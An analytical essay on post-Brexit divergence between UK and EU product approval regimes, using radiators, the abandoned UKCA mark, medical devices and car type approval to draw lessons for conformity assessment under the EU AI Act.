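# Regulatory Divergence Between Neighbouring AI Jurisdictions: Costs and Effects on Safety

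## What does it take to sell a regulated product in two neighbouring markets?

Regulatory divergence occurs when the rules of two jurisdictions grow apart, or when one jurisdiction stops accepting approvals issued by the other. It matters most between neighbours that trade heavily. The United Kingdom left the European Union's single market at the end of 2020, but in the year to September 2025 the EU still took 42% of British exports and supplied 49% of British imports (Barnard, Dayan and colleagues, 2026, *UK-EU Alignment and Divergence*). In 2024 the EU passed a single law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which places fixed duties on the companies that build and sell AI systems, while Britain asked its existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields.

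People disagree about whether separate regimes make AI safer. One hypothesis is that they do, because each regulator can try a different approach and independently check what its neighbour has approved, so one regulator may catch the other's mistakes. The other is that they make AI less safe, because duplicate approvals take up the time of the few qualified assessors, and companies can take their products to whichever regulator is least demanding.

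Judging between the two requires knowing something about what assessors do before a product goes on sale, and how a regulatory border affects their work. The best documented recent case is Britain's exit from the EU's system for approving goods. A household radiator is a good example because the test is simple and its price is public.

### From legal requirement to mark

The EU's Construction Products Regulation of 2011 requires the maker of a radiator sold in the EU to measure its heat output in the same way as every competitor and to publish the result in a signed "declaration of performance". For the most part, the regulation does not set how much heat a radiator must give off.

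The method of measurement comes from EN 442, a harmonised technical standard. EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's online law database, defines a harmonised standard as one that a European standards body adopts at the request of the European Commission. For most goods, following the harmonised standard earns a legal presumption that the product meets the law, and a maker may instead prove safety some other way. For construction products, however, an assessor may use only the methods in the standard, according to the Group of Notified Bodies' *Guidance to notified bodies on the Assessment and Verification of Constancy* (2026), written for the organisations that do the testing.

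Next comes conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirements. How much of it an outsider must do depends on the product. *Regulation (EU) No 305/2011* (2011), the formal name of the construction law, contains a ladder of systems, and the Commission assigns each type of product to a rung:

- Under System 4 the maker does everything, with no outside body at all.
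- Under System 3 the maker controls its own production and picks the samples, and an independent laboratory tests them.
- Under System 1+ an independent body picks the samples, tests them, inspects the factory, keeps returning to it, and tests further samples from the plant or the warehouse. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

One product can fall under two systems. A suspended ceiling may need System 1 for its reaction to fire and System 3 for its mechanical strength. Radiators fall under System 3. A medical scanner goes through the same sequence under a separate law, with far more outside scrutiny.

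A radiator maker sends samples to a laboratory. Politecnico di Milano charges €600 for a full test of one model, or €510 per model for ten or more, according to *Tariff & Procedures* (2026). Its technicians measure the heat output at three temperatures, check the dimensions, and put the radiator under pressure to see whether it leaks or breaks. The work takes about 15 days, and the laboratory releases the report once the customer has paid.

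The maker then writes the declaration. Roxor Group, a supplier in Halifax, publishes a set of these under the title *EU Declaration of Conformity* (2021). For one radiator, the declaration lists a heat output of 1,066 watts when the radiator is on average 50 degrees warmer than the room and 584 watts when it is 30 degrees warmer, along with the system (3), the standard and the laboratory's number. After that, the maker puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product meets EU requirements. No authority awards it, and the maker alone is responsible for its accuracy, even if a laboratory did the testing.

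Checks continue after the sale. In Great Britain, local Trading Standards officers and a national regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), carry them out. OPSS reports that in 2025/26 it led the response to more than 103,000 dangerous heat-pump tumble dryers and stopped the supply of fire-rated plywood that broke the rules.

A laboratory test before sale cannot stop a radiator seller from advertising a different heat output afterwards. Some suppliers quote output at a temperature difference of 60 degrees instead of the standard 50 and 30, according to Myson's *When heat output claims don't add up* (2026). A buyer who pays for 1,000 watts may get about 800 in a system that runs at a difference of 50 degrees. Roxor's published formula supports this, since its 1,066-watt radiator would give roughly 1,320 watts at 60 degrees, or 24% more. Myson competes with the suppliers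 it complains about and doesn't say how many there are, though an OPSS official has publicly backed the manufacturers' campaign, as Professional Builders Merchant reported in *MARC issues a reminder for merchants concerning radiator compliance*.

### Who checks the assessors, and who pays them

A laboratory's report normally counts only if the laboratory is accredited, meaning that a national body has formally found it competent and impartial. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), a not-for-profit company which the government appoints. UKAS's *Applying to become a UK Approved Body* (2021) describes the process. The application fee is £1,500 plus tax. UKAS reviews the applicant's documents, then sends a lead assessor and technical experts to its offices and sometimes to its clients' sites. The applicant has up to three months to correct any failings, and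 someone who took no part in the assessment makes the decision. Accreditation lasts four years, with regular visits during that time.

An accredited organisation has legal authority only once a government minister appoints it. Within the EU, the member state notifies the Commission and the other member states of its choice, which is why such an organisation is called a notified body. An Italian ministry appointed the Milan laboratory, which is notified body number 1695. Since 2021, the equivalent under the law of Great Britain has been called an approved body.

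The manufacturer pays for all of this, and the Group of Notified Bodies insists that nobody else, whether an importer, a competitor or a public authority, can hire a notified body to act in that role. The assessor therefore earns its living from the companies it judges. *Regulation (EU) No 305/2011* tries to limit this conflict of interest by barring assessors from designing, making, selling or advising on the products they assess, and from tying the pay of senior managers and assessment staff to the number or results of their assessments. The pay rule does not cover the income of the organisation itself, which can still lose customers if it becomes known for strictness.

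### When a border appears

Until the end of 2020, a report from any notified laboratory, whether in Milan or Bracknell, was accepted throughout the EU and the UK. On 1 January 2021 that market split in two, although the rules for radiators barely changed.

Britain had copied the EU regulation into its own law. Little changed in the annex on assessment, except that a laboratory "notified" to test construction products in the EU original, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 568/2014* (2014), became one "approved" to do so. Harmonised standards became "designated standards" with the same content. The British edition of the radiator standard, BSI's *Radiators and convectors* (2014), is the European standard with a British cover. British notified bodies became approved bodies overnight and kept their four-digit numbers. Britain also introduced a new mark, UKCA, for goods that meet the rules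 of Great Britain.

From that day, however, the EU stopped accepting mandatory assessments by British bodies. *European Union*, the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of the Commission's guide to product rules, notes that the EU also no longer recognises UKAS as a valid accreditor. On the British side, an approved body had to be legally established in the UK or, in some cases, in a country with a recognition treaty. A maker that wanted both marks on a radiator therefore needed assessments from two laboratories, under two laws with the same requirements.

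For some products, getting a second certificate was mostly paperwork. A British body could take over the file from its EU counterpart and issue a new certificate without necessarily repeating the tests, according to officials' 2021 presentation, hosted by UKAS. This was not possible for radiators, because System 3 ends in a test report and involves no certificate. British laboratories told the government that they could not normally put their name on another laboratory's report unless they had taken part in the testing. In June 2022 ministers announced that makers could rely on older EU tests to use the UKCA mark, but they never passed the legislation to allow this. The regulator instead promised not to take action over the use of tests done before 31 December 2022, according to the government's guidance, *Construction Products Regulation in Great Britain*.

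Britain later gave up on making its own mark compulsory for most goods, radiators included, and went on accepting the CE mark. A radiator maker now faces this set of options:

| Mark, and who did the testing | Great Britain | Northern Ireland | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKCA, UK approved body | Accepted | Not accepted alone | Not accepted |
| CE with the extra UKNI mark, UK body | Accepted | Accepted | Not accepted |
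| CE, EU notified body | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Only a test by an EU notified body is accepted in both markets. An Italian manufacturer can use its home test to sell in Britain, but a British manufacturer that exports to Italy must hire an assessor in the EU. Barnard and colleagues call this a structural disadvantage for British manufacturers.

The middle column exists because Northern Ireland shares a land border with the Republic of Ireland, an EU member. To avoid checks on that border, the UK and the EU agreed that Northern Ireland would keep following most EU rules for goods. The United Kingdom therefore has two product regimes, and some assessors work in both. For example, the government's register entry for *BSRIA LTD* (2020), a testing organisation in Bracknell, lists it as an approved body for Great Britain and a notified body for Northern Ireland, with the same radiator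 standard in its scope.

These problems affect a product much less if it needs no outside assessor. Under System 4, the maker can put either mark on goods for Great Britain as long as they meet the underlying requirements, and no laboratory has to repeat any tests. Exporters still face other costs because they are based abroad. Roxor's declarations, for example, name a company in County Wicklow as its representative. Since 2024, EU law has also required companies that sell consumer products in the EU to have a contact point there. Barnard and colleagues put the cost at €150 per product per year and judge that it has priced many smaller firms out of selling to the EU and Northern Ireland.

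### Rules that change and approvals that lapse

The radiator case helps distinguish two kinds of divergence that are often confused. The rules can differ, so that a product legal on one side is illegal on the other, or they can be identical while each side refuses to accept the other's assessors. On 1 January 2021, radiator makers faced almost entirely the second problem, and much of the British evidence from the following years concerns it. That evidence is useful for estimating the cost of doing the same check twice, but much less useful for judging whether two different sets of safety rules protect people better than one.

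The content of the rules did diverge, in two ways. Active divergence happens when a jurisdiction changes its own rules. British financial regulation is the usual example. In October 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority proposed to end the public naming of firms that hold large bets on falling share prices. Passive divergence happens when a jurisdiction doesn't match its neighbour's changes. For goods, this has been far more common. Barnard and colleagues list new EU limits on harmful substances in toys, a common USB-C charger, tighter packaging rules and a digital "product passport", none of which Great Britain had matched by February 2026. They attribute this more to a lack of inclination than to any wish to be different. In July 2025 Parliament gave ministers powers to copy EU product rules, but they had not used them by February 2026.

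Construction law has begun to diverge in the same way. On 8 January 2026 the EU replaced several articles of its 2011 regulation and tightened the conditions under which notified bodies may subcontract their work, but the British copy of the regulation did not change.

This kind of drift can make lost recognition harder to restore. The Group of Notified Bodies points out that a maker may have to repeat its assessment when the test methods in a standard change. If the EU revised the radiator test and Britain kept the old one, a single report could no longer satisfy both laws, even if each side fully trusted the other's laboratories. Northern Ireland would follow the EU's new test, so goods moving from Great Britain to Belfast would face different rules within one country. Keeping the old rules also carries a safety risk, because products that no longer meet EU rules may be sold in Great Britain,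 where they remain legal.

### Why the marking of goods bears on AI

The EU built its AI Act from the same parts. The Act singles out "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to steer a medical device. It requires their makers to meet a set of requirements on matters like data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Harmonised standards are to supply the technical detail and the legal presumption. The maker carries out a conformity assessment, in some cases with a notified body, and then applies the CE mark, and public authorities police the market afterwards. (The Act's duties arrive in stages, on a timetable that the EU has since revised.)

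The choice between self-assessment and an outside body therefore matters as much for AI as for radiators. Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, assess their own products. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, and AI in a medical scanner goes through the same outside assessment as the scanner. If radiators are any guide, refusing to recognise foreign assessors would most affect the makers of these biometric systems and of AI in medical scanners, and would hardly affect the makers of recruitment software.

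The comparison with AI has limits. A radiator has an agreed test that measures its heat output in watts, and the radiators made next year will be the same as the one tested. Under the rules for construction products, changing a product can require its maker to start the assessment again, and many AI systems change every few months.

When Britain and the EU stopped sharing assessors in 2021, their product rules were identical. Their AI rules differ from the start, and Britain has no general approval scheme for AI, so a British developer has no domestic certificate that the EU could recognise.

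## What happened to Britain's plan to replace the CE mark?

Ministers abandoned most of the plan in stages, although they carried out a parallel one for cars. In 2019 the government made regulations to replace the CE mark in Great Britain with UKCA. According to CMS's *Recent UKCA announcement not all that it seems*, a law firm's commentary from August 2023, the aim was a British certification process that would in time let product standards move away from the EU's. Firms originally had to switch by 31 December 2020, the day Britain left the single market. The government first put this back to 1 January 2022, and then changed the date several more times:

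| Announced | Products | CE mark to count until | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Most goods | 1 January 2023 | More time to prepare |
| Late 2022 | Most goods | 31 December 2024 | Less burden on firms in a weak economy |
| Late 2022 | Construction products | 30 June 2025 | More time to prepare |
| 1 August 2023 | Goods under 18 sets of regulations | No end date | Avoiding a "cliff-edge" |
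| 2 September 2024 | Construction products | No end date for now | Wider reform still to come |
| 21 October 2026 | Medical devices that meet current EU rules | No end date, if Parliament agrees | Less duplicate work, safer supply |
| 21 October 2026 | Medical devices approved under older EU rules | 31 December 2028, if Parliament agrees | Matching the EU's own timetable |

A Conservative government made the decisions up to 2023 and a Labour government made the later ones, so the retreat was not the result of one party changing its mind about Brexit.

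### From postponement to reversal

In late 2022 ministers still expected the UKCA mark to become compulsory. *UK firms given extended deadline to apply new product safety marking*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the concessions that came with that year's extension. Until the end of 2027, firms could put the UKCA mark on a label or an accompanying document instead of on the product, and could base the mark on any CE assessment finished by the end of 2024. Zoe Betts, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said the delay would give businesses more freedom to concentrate on growth in difficult economic conditions.

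On 1 August 2023 the Department for Business and Trade dropped the deadline for the goods it regulates, so firms could use either mark on them. It said it wanted to prevent a "cliff-edge moment" at the end of 2024, according to Pinsent Masons' *Deadline for new UKCA product marking extended 'indefinitely'*. The US International Trade Administration's *United Kingdom Extends CE Mark Recognition* lists the 18 sets of regulations affected, which cover toys, fireworks, machinery, lifts, gas appliances, radio and electrical equipment, protective clothing, aerosols, pleasure boats, measuring instruments and several kinds of pressure equipment.

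Betts now thought the delay might be the "death knell" for the UKCA mark. She reasoned that a company selling in both Britain and the EU needs the CE mark anyway and would have little reason to pay for another.

CMS expected the reversal to be "very frustrating" for companies that had spent considerable time and money on UKCA because ministers had insisted for years that the CE mark would no longer be accepted. CMS did not say how many companies this affected. Their certificates remained valid in Great Britain, but a competitor that had ignored the deadline could now sell the same goods there without a UKCA certificate.

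It was also unclear whether ministers had cancelled the plan or postponed it again. The government's announcement quoted the Federation of Small Businesses as saying the change would "allow time for small businesses to adjust to the UKCA marking system", which only makes sense if the system was still coming. CMS noted that the announcement described using the CE mark "alongside" UKCA, and concluded that a British-only regime was still on the agenda.

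The list also had gaps. Most consumer electronics must meet electrical safety rules and separate rules that restrict hazardous substances. Of these, only the electrical safety rules were among the 18. CMS pointed out that until other departments declared their position, a manufacturer could not be sure that a CE mark would cover the whole product.

### Construction products

The new policy did not cover the radiators described earlier, because they are construction products, which a different department regulates. A gas boiler's safety approval came under the policy in August 2023, while the radiators connected to it still faced a deadline of 30 June 2025. Pinsent Masons noted that the industry had repeatedly asked for the same approach across all sectors.

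The building trade had received a longer extension in 2022 than other industries. Fiona Cameron, another lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed it in *Further delay to deadline for new UKCA marking on construction products*, but said questions remained about "the resourcing and capacity for testing in Great Britain".

On 2 September 2024, ten months before the deadline, the building safety minister told Parliament that the CE mark would remain available. According to the government's guidance, *Construction Products Regulation in Great Britain*, the mark's longer-term future depends on wider reforms, on which the government consulted between February and May 2025. A firm that wants both marks on a product must write two declarations of performance, one for each regime.

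According to the guidance, when the government moved the deadline for construction products to 1 January 2023, it clarified that ending recognition of the CE mark would need additional legislation. The deadline that builders' suppliers were preparing for was therefore a statement of what ministers intended to do, and the CE mark would still have been recognised if Parliament had done nothing.

### Medical devices

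The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, kept to the plan for longer. In August 2023 it confirmed that devices would get no indefinite extension. Instead, the government set time limits in law. Devices approved under the EU's older directives could enter the market until the end of June 2028 at the latest. For devices that met the EU's newer and stricter regulations, the government planned to require a separate British mark by 2030 (Law, 2026, *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*).

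*MHRA proposes indefinite acceptance of CE-marked medical devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that most manufacturers had put off the move to UKCA while the agency developed another route to market for devices approved by trusted foreign regulators. As a result, about 90% of devices on the British market still relied on the CE mark. The agency would have had to bring nearly the whole market through a new process by 2030 or see products disappear from hospitals.

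In July 2025 the MHRA said it would consult on indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices, and the consultation ran from 16 February to 10 April 2026. *Medical devices regulations* (2026), the page that launched the consultation, defines recognition as accepting these devices "without any domestic pre-market review". It also proposes a separate route for devices that Britain places in a higher risk class than the EU does.

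This time there was organised opposition, and it came from patients. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) breaks down the 1,056 responses:

- 608 (58%) supported recognition for all the devices in question.
- 335 opposed it.
- 102 wanted it only for devices that Britain puts in the same risk class as the EU or a lower one.
- 11 had no opinion.

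Seven of the nine patient groups that replied opposed broad recognition. The government's response records concerns about safety oversight and about who would be accountable if no British body had reviewed a device.

On 21 October 2026 the government decided to go ahead with indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, promised "long-term certainty", and Steve Lee of the ABHI, the device makers' trade association, called the decision "significant and welcome", according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). Gerard Hanratty, a health lawyer, blamed uncertainty since Brexit for fragmented investment and for small firms losing interest in the British market. The government expects the change to cut duplicate work for manufacturers, but it did not estimate the savings.

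The law has not changed yet, although much of the coverage treated the matter as settled. Ministers still need legislation and Parliament's approval, which the MHRA hopes to have before 30 June 2028, when the first of the existing limits takes effect. The plan would not give indefinite recognition to devices approved under the older directives. The government intends to extend their June 2028 limit only until the EU's own transition ends, currently on 31 December 2028. Elaine Gemmell of InnoScot Health, which helps develop inventions by NHS staff in Scotland, said in *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices* the day after the announcement that this limit no longer applied, but it stands until Parliament changes it.

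Manufacturers of recognised devices will still have to register them with the MHRA, monitor them under British rules once they are in use, and, if based abroad, appoint a responsible person in the UK. The UKCA route also remains, but the MHRA wants to narrow its focus to innovative technologies reaching the market for the first time, including AI as a medical device. That would be more useful than its original role, since British reviewers would be examining products that nobody in the EU had already assessed.

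### One mark for EU makers, two for British exporters

The reversals mean that the other goods they covered, like radiators, can be sold in both Great Britain and the EU after one CE assessment, but a British exporter whose product needs an outside assessor must hire one that the EU recognises. The UKCA mark therefore mainly suits firms with no plans to sell outside Great Britain.

Britain tried to get recognition in return by proposing a mutual recognition agreement on conformity assessment, under which each side would accept tests by the other's bodies, but the European Commission refused. By contrast, a British trade deal with India lets Indian bodies apply to certify toys, machinery and textiles for the British market, and gives British bodies the same right in India, according to the *UK-EU Regulatory Divergence Tracker* (Reland, 2026), a quarterly survey from the research network UK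 in a Changing Europe.

One-sided recognition also means that British shops can sell goods made to two different sets of rules. In January 2026 a new EU regulation on toys came into force, with four and a half years for industry to adapt. It automatically bans from toys any substance that the EU identifies as hazardous. From about the middle of 2030, toys made for the EU market and sold in Britain with a CE mark will have to meet that ban, while toys with a UKCA mark will only have to meet the older British limits, unless ministers copy the EU's change. When the government introduced its product safety bill, it warned that keeping an outdated version of the toy rules "could compromise safety", but Reland found no sign that it had acted.

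CMS had raised a harder version of this problem in 2023, when it asked what would happen if EU standards diverged from Britain's without simply being stricter. A CE-marked product might then meet every EU rule but break a British one, and Britain would have to choose between enforcing its rule and keeping its promise to accept the mark.

### Cars, where the separate approval went ahead

Cars need a type approval instead of the UKCA mark. A type approval is a certificate for a model of vehicle. The approval authority checks that the design meets the rules and that the manufacturer has controls to build every car to that design.

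*Dual marking vehicles under the GB type-approval scheme* (2025), a government call for evidence, describes how Britain left the EU's vehicle approval scheme at the start of 2021 and replaced it in two steps. At first the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British authority, issued a "provisional" approval to any manufacturer that could show a valid EU one. This was quick, but the agency made no formal check of its own that the factory could keep production consistent. In December 2022 the government legislated for a full British scheme. It applied to new models from 1 February 2024 and, as the last provisional approvals ran out, to all new cars from February 2026.

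The full scheme doesn't usually require a second set of tests. Britain and the EU both accept approvals under United Nations vehicle regulations, so a manufacturer can use the same braking approval in both places. In the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Minister urges industry readiness*, the roads minister of the time said the aim was for manufacturers to get both approvals "on the basis of a single set of tests". In *Vehicle type approval*, a statement to Parliament, a later transport minister, Lightwood (2025), says the government's default is to stay aligned with EU rules and that it no longer requires two approvals for the parts that make automatic emergency calls.

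Most large manufacturers already hold EU approvals, and the EU took about 54% of British car exports in 2024. The scheme seems to have gone ahead smoothly in Great Britain but caused trouble in Northern Ireland, where EU rules on goods still apply and a new car needs either an EU approval or a British certificate issued to EU requirements.

Under the provisional scheme, every car sold in Great Britain had to carry an EU approval mark, so a dealer in Belfast could sell it too. The full scheme dropped that requirement. 4ni's *NI Motorists Face Reduced Choice and Rising Costs* (2026) reports that Nissan, Renault, Vauxhall and Peugeot then chose British approval alone for certain models. Dealers in Northern Ireland can't sell those models new. They also lose access to unsold stock in Great Britain, which manufacturers often sell at a discount.

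BBC's *Brexit means 'less choice, more cost' for new car sales* reported that Jeff McCartney of the dealership Charles Hurst spoke to politicians at Stormont, Northern Ireland's assembly, in November 2025. He said that Vauxhall's retail sales so far that year were up 16% in the UK but down 59% in Northern Ireland. This was only one brand, and he had an obvious interest in choosing a bad example. Reland gives a broader figure from a major dealership, which said in September 2025 that new car registrations were up 9% in the UK and down 15% in Northern Ireland. Neither comparison separates the effect of type approval from other causes. However, the timing fits, because manufacturers had been moving models onto the full scheme since early 2024, and general demand for cars is unlikely to have diverged that far within one country.

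The government thinks the problem is real but limited. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, it blamed "a small number of manufacturers" for having cars approved separately for the two markets. According to the call for evidence, many of the British-only cars are technically identical to those sold in the EU and lack only the mark. Officials did not know why the mark was missing, but suspected that some firms were anticipating a future split in the rules. They also believed that a few manufacturers were building cars for Great Britain without safety or environmental technology that the EU requires. In July 2026 the government decided to close some of that gap by requiring 18 safety technologies in mass-produced vehicles, according to the Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026).

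In December 2025 Lightwood told Parliament that, unless manufacturers voluntarily changed their practice, ministers would legislate to require both British and EU approval for every new vehicle sold in Great Britain. This would restore the main feature of the provisional scheme, whose last approvals were due to expire two months later. British approval would again depend on EU approval, but the agency would now also check the factories.

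Ministers had still not fixed the problem ten months later. In March 2026 the Northern Ireland Scrutiny Committee (2026) asked the government for a timetable. In October the Northern Irish MP Gregory Campbell complained that his question about when the problem would be resolved "remains unanswered" (4ni, *Campbell Urges Govt To End Barriers For Northern Ireland Car Dealers*, 2026). He wants any car approved in Great Britain to be saleable in Northern Ireland. Reland notes that this would need the EU's agreement, and that the EU might fear that cars built below its standards would cross the open Irish border.

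### A failed policy, or a mistake caught in time?

Judged by its 2019 aim, the UKCA plan failed. Few manufacturers that sell abroad have a reason to use the mark, and Britain now accepts most of the goods it covers based on EU assessments. Where British product rules have diverged from the EU's, it is usually because the EU changed its rules and Britain did not, which required no new mark.

Ministers could reply that they prevented something worse. That is hard to check, because the CE mark never stopped counting for any of the goods in the table, and nobody knows how many products would have left the market if it had. Cars are the closest thing to a test. They suggest that a large market can insist on its own approval without shortages when the manufacturers are big and can reuse their tests. Many goods that would have needed the UKCA mark come from much smaller firms, and makers of products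 such as radiators would have had to pay for new tests. I find it likely that some of them would have left, though

 the British market is large enough that most would probably have paid and stayed.

Northern Ireland shows the risk that manufacturers will stop making products for the smaller of two neighbouring markets. Alastair Peoples of the National Franchised Dealership Association, the car dealers' trade body, told the BBC that manufacturers were starting to make vehicles only for "their biggest market, Great Britain". Great Britain is itself the smaller neighbour of the EU. The comparison is loose, since Great Britain buys far more cars, toys and scanners than Northern Ireland does, but a firm with modest British sales would also have to decide whether they justified meeting separate rules.

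Ministers changed course too late. They extended the deadline in late 2022, only weeks or months before it was due, and reversed the policy in August 2023, four years after the original regulations. By then, firms that had believed the government had paid for assessments they did not need, while those that waited had saved their money. Device makers behaved as if they had learned this, and they were right. If a British government sets another deadline for a separate national mark, firms will have good reason to wait again, and the more of them that wait, the harder the deadline will be to enforce.

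## Why could British test bodies not certify everything in time?

Ministers asked British test bodies to repeat years of old tests within months, and then moved the deadline so often that few laboratories saw a reason to expand. Radiators are the best documented case. In 2021 Great Britain had one body approved to test radiators and other "heat emitters", BSRIA in Bracknell, while the EU had eight. Barnard and colleagues state as fact that BSRIA had to clear 64 years' worth of approvals in seven months, but this figure began as a rough estimate in a press release.

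### Where the 64 years come from

In 2021, manufacturers had until the end of the year to switch to the UKCA mark. Actuate UK (2021), an alliance of building engineering trade bodies, asked for more time in a press release that Designing Buildings' *UKCA mark transition extension for construction products requested* dates to 16 June. The release quoted Tom Garrigan, BSRIA's technical director, who said that eight notified bodies in Europe tested heat emitters. If each handled about as many samples a year as BSRIA did, 64 years' worth of retesting had to happen in less than seven months.

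He did not show his working, but eight laboratories times eight years makes 64, and the EU's construction products law had taken effect eight years earlier, in 2013. He was probably counting every test that the EU laboratories had done under that law, with one year of BSRIA's work as the unit. If so, the backlog had built up over about eight years.

To finish 64 years of testing in seven months, BSRIA would have had to work at about 110 times its normal rate. The EU's eight laboratories could not have met the British deadline either, because on Garrigan's assumption they took eight years to do the tests the first time. Eight British laboratories of the same size would have needed just as long, so Britain's problem was not only a shortage of test bodies, as Barnard and colleagues' comparison of one British body with eight in the EU suggests.

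His estimate is probably too high, since it includes models that makers never sold in Britain or had stopped making. Building Construction Design's *Post-Brexit products certification postponed to avoid supply crisis* gives a lower one. It reports that the only British laboratory could test 250 radiators a year and that more than 5,000 needed retesting, which comes to 20 years of work. The table shows how far BSRIA would have had to raise its output to meet each successive deadline, starting in June 2021 and ignoring any new models:

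| Deadline | Time available | With a 64-year backlog | With a 20-year backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 7 months | 110 times normal output | 34 times |
| End of 2022 | 19 months | 40 times | 13 times |
| June 2025 | 4 years | 16 times | 5 times |

On the lower estimate, five laboratories of BSRIA's size could have finished by June 2025. The later deadline could therefore have been met with four more laboratories, but nobody built them. In December 2022 BSRIA was still the only accredited British body for products such as radiators, according to Actuate UK.

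### The rule against old test reports

The backlog existed because a test by an EU laboratory did not count towards the UKCA mark. In kbbreview's *Industry fights ruling that will make most radiators illegal to sell*, the industry said it had understood that radiator makers could transfer their existing test certificates, since the British and European tests are identical. Officials were still ruling out such transfers in October 2021, in webinar answers published by UKAS (2021).

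Products under the stricter systems were easier to certify, because a British body could issue its own certificate based on the EU body's file. In February 2021 the Fire Industry Association (FIA) met most of the approved bodies that deal with fire products. According to the FIA's *UK Approved Bodies clarify key questions on the UKCA mark and processes*, the bodies expected to issue about 12,000 certificates across all construction products and were confident of finishing before the end of the year, as long as manufacturers did not all wait until the last moment. The FIA noted that its industry was less sure.

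As a result, a fire alarm could get British approval after a paperwork review, while a radiator needed a full retest. If a second regulator's check is useful because it may catch the first one's mistakes, the fire alarm needed the full retest more than the radiator did.

According to the FIA, the government and the approved bodies worried that simply accepting the old EU reports would favour makers who had used EU laboratories, since those who had tested in Britain already needed a retest to sell in the EU. This concern was reasonable, but the government eventually gave the makers who had used EU laboratories that advantage anyway.

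The rule also had an exception for new tests. In January 2022 UKAS's *UK CPR* (2022), a one-page technical bulletin, confirmed that an approved laboratory could subcontract them abroad, as long as it held accreditation for the same test and took responsibility for the result. A report that the Milan laboratory had already written for a radiator maker did not count in Britain, but a new report would if BSRIA hired that laboratory to repeat the test.

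The regulator's promise to tolerate the older EU tests finally removed the radiator backlog, even though no new laboratory opened. That is good evidence that the rule on old reports caused most of the immediate problem. The rule doesn't explain everything, because if Britain had stopped accepting the CE mark, each new model would still have needed a British test, and British laboratories would have had to grow.

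### Why laboratories did not expand

Industry bodies blamed a shortage of trained people and equipment. In November 2021 the Construction Leadership Council, which brings together industry leaders and government, wrote to ministers that laboratories had to recruit and train staff, who then needed authorisation from UKAS (The Construction Index). The council added that testing and certifying a single product could take a year or more (Specification Online, *Industry's 'urgent concern' about product marking raised with ministers*, 2021). Hardy Giesler, chief executive of the British Board of Agrément, a large certification body, told Building Design that ordering and calibrating new equipment could take up to a year (*Uncertainty and shortage of testing capacity leaves UK in limbo*).

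These delays do not explain why there was still only one radiator laboratory at the end of 2022. The government published its plan in 2019, and a radiator test takes about two weeks. A company that ordered equipment when the plan came out could have been testing well before the end of 2022.

Slow accreditation is an even weaker explanation. *A looming crisis for UK Conformity Assessment post Brexit?* (2021), by BMTA, the trade association for British test laboratories, counted 39 approved bodies for construction products. Paul Morrell and Anneliese Day's independent review for the government put the number at 45 in December 2021 and 53 when it was published in April 2023 (*Introduction and executive summary*). New bodies were being approved, though evidently none to test radiators.

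The number of approved bodies is a poor guide to capacity. BMTA warned that the government had built its list of 106 approved bodies for all products by copying every British entry in the EU's database. The list showed 37 approvals for two kinds of weighing and measuring equipment, but most belonged to local councils that had stopped doing the work, and only two or three bodies were still active. Many other approved bodies had relied on EU customers and lost that income on 1 January 2021, just as ministers wanted them to expand.

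Expansion was harder to justify because the backlog was a one-off. At the Politecnico di Milano's price of €510 a model, retesting 5,000 radiators would have brought in about €2.5 million in total. If makers had launched those models over eight years, normal demand would have been around 600 tests a year, worth roughly €300,000 and enough for two or three laboratories of BSRIA's size. Clearing the backlog in a single year would have taken twenty. British prices may differ from Italian ones, but any investor would still have had to find a use for the extra laboratories afterwards.

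Even the one-off income depended on the government keeping to its deadline. BMTA's *Here's why the UK is struggling to engage Conformity Assessment Bodies* contains the most detailed account of what happened when it did not. The author is an unnamed British assessment body:

- In 2020 it hired certification staff, ran a worldwide marketing campaign and planned new laboratories for System 3 products. When the government extended the deadline by a year, it shelved almost all of the laboratory plans.
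- In 2021 it kept expanding its other services, but many clients stopped committing to UKCA certificates. They lobbied for another extension instead, on the grounds that there were too few assessors. They got one in August.
- By 2022 demand was a fraction of its level in 2019 and 2020. The company stopped all expansion in Britain and put its effort into its EU business.

The company concluded that the British system was "simply not investable". Each extension reduced orders, the lack of orders discouraged investment, and the resulting shortage was used to justify the next extension. This account comes from one anonymous company and was published by an association that represents laboratories. However, Giesler and Peter Caplehorn described the same problem to Building Design in early 2022. Giesler said test companies could not plan because they did not know how much demand there would be.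 Caplehorn, chief executive of the Construction Products Association, which represents manufacturers, said they would not invest without a clear market.

Ministers made the mistrust worse by denying that they would delay. In late 2022 the government told the trade magazine Building there would be no further postponement. A month later it postponed the change for construction products to 2025, according to Building's *Replacement scheme won't come into force until 2025*. Morrell later told MPs that people who had spent a lot preparing for the UK mark had "lost some credibility in their boardrooms" (Levelling Up, Housing and Communities Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

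Some companies did invest. Warringtonfire, a testing company, opened an accredited laboratory in High Wycombe for the screws and other fixings used in timber buildings, to help with the rush expected before the June 2025 deadline (Torque Expo's *Manufacturers urged not to delay testing*). A firm deadline could therefore bring in new testing capacity, at least for some products. But in September 2024 ministers dropped that deadline too, so the rush Warringtonfire had prepared for was no longer necessary.

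It is hard to say how much testing a permanent British system would have needed. Caplehorn, who was campaigning against the requirement, said the work would take "many decades" if it all had to happen in the UK, and doubted that manufacturers would take part (Business Manchester, *UK construction products testing system won't be ready by 2025*, 2023). Industry leaders claimed in October 2022 that global manufacturers had already withdrawn products from Britain, but they did not name any or say how many (Specification Online, *Government urged to delay introduction of CA Marking for two years*, 2022). The radiator figures are the only ones anyone can check, and they also come from the industry.

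### What the testing system was missing

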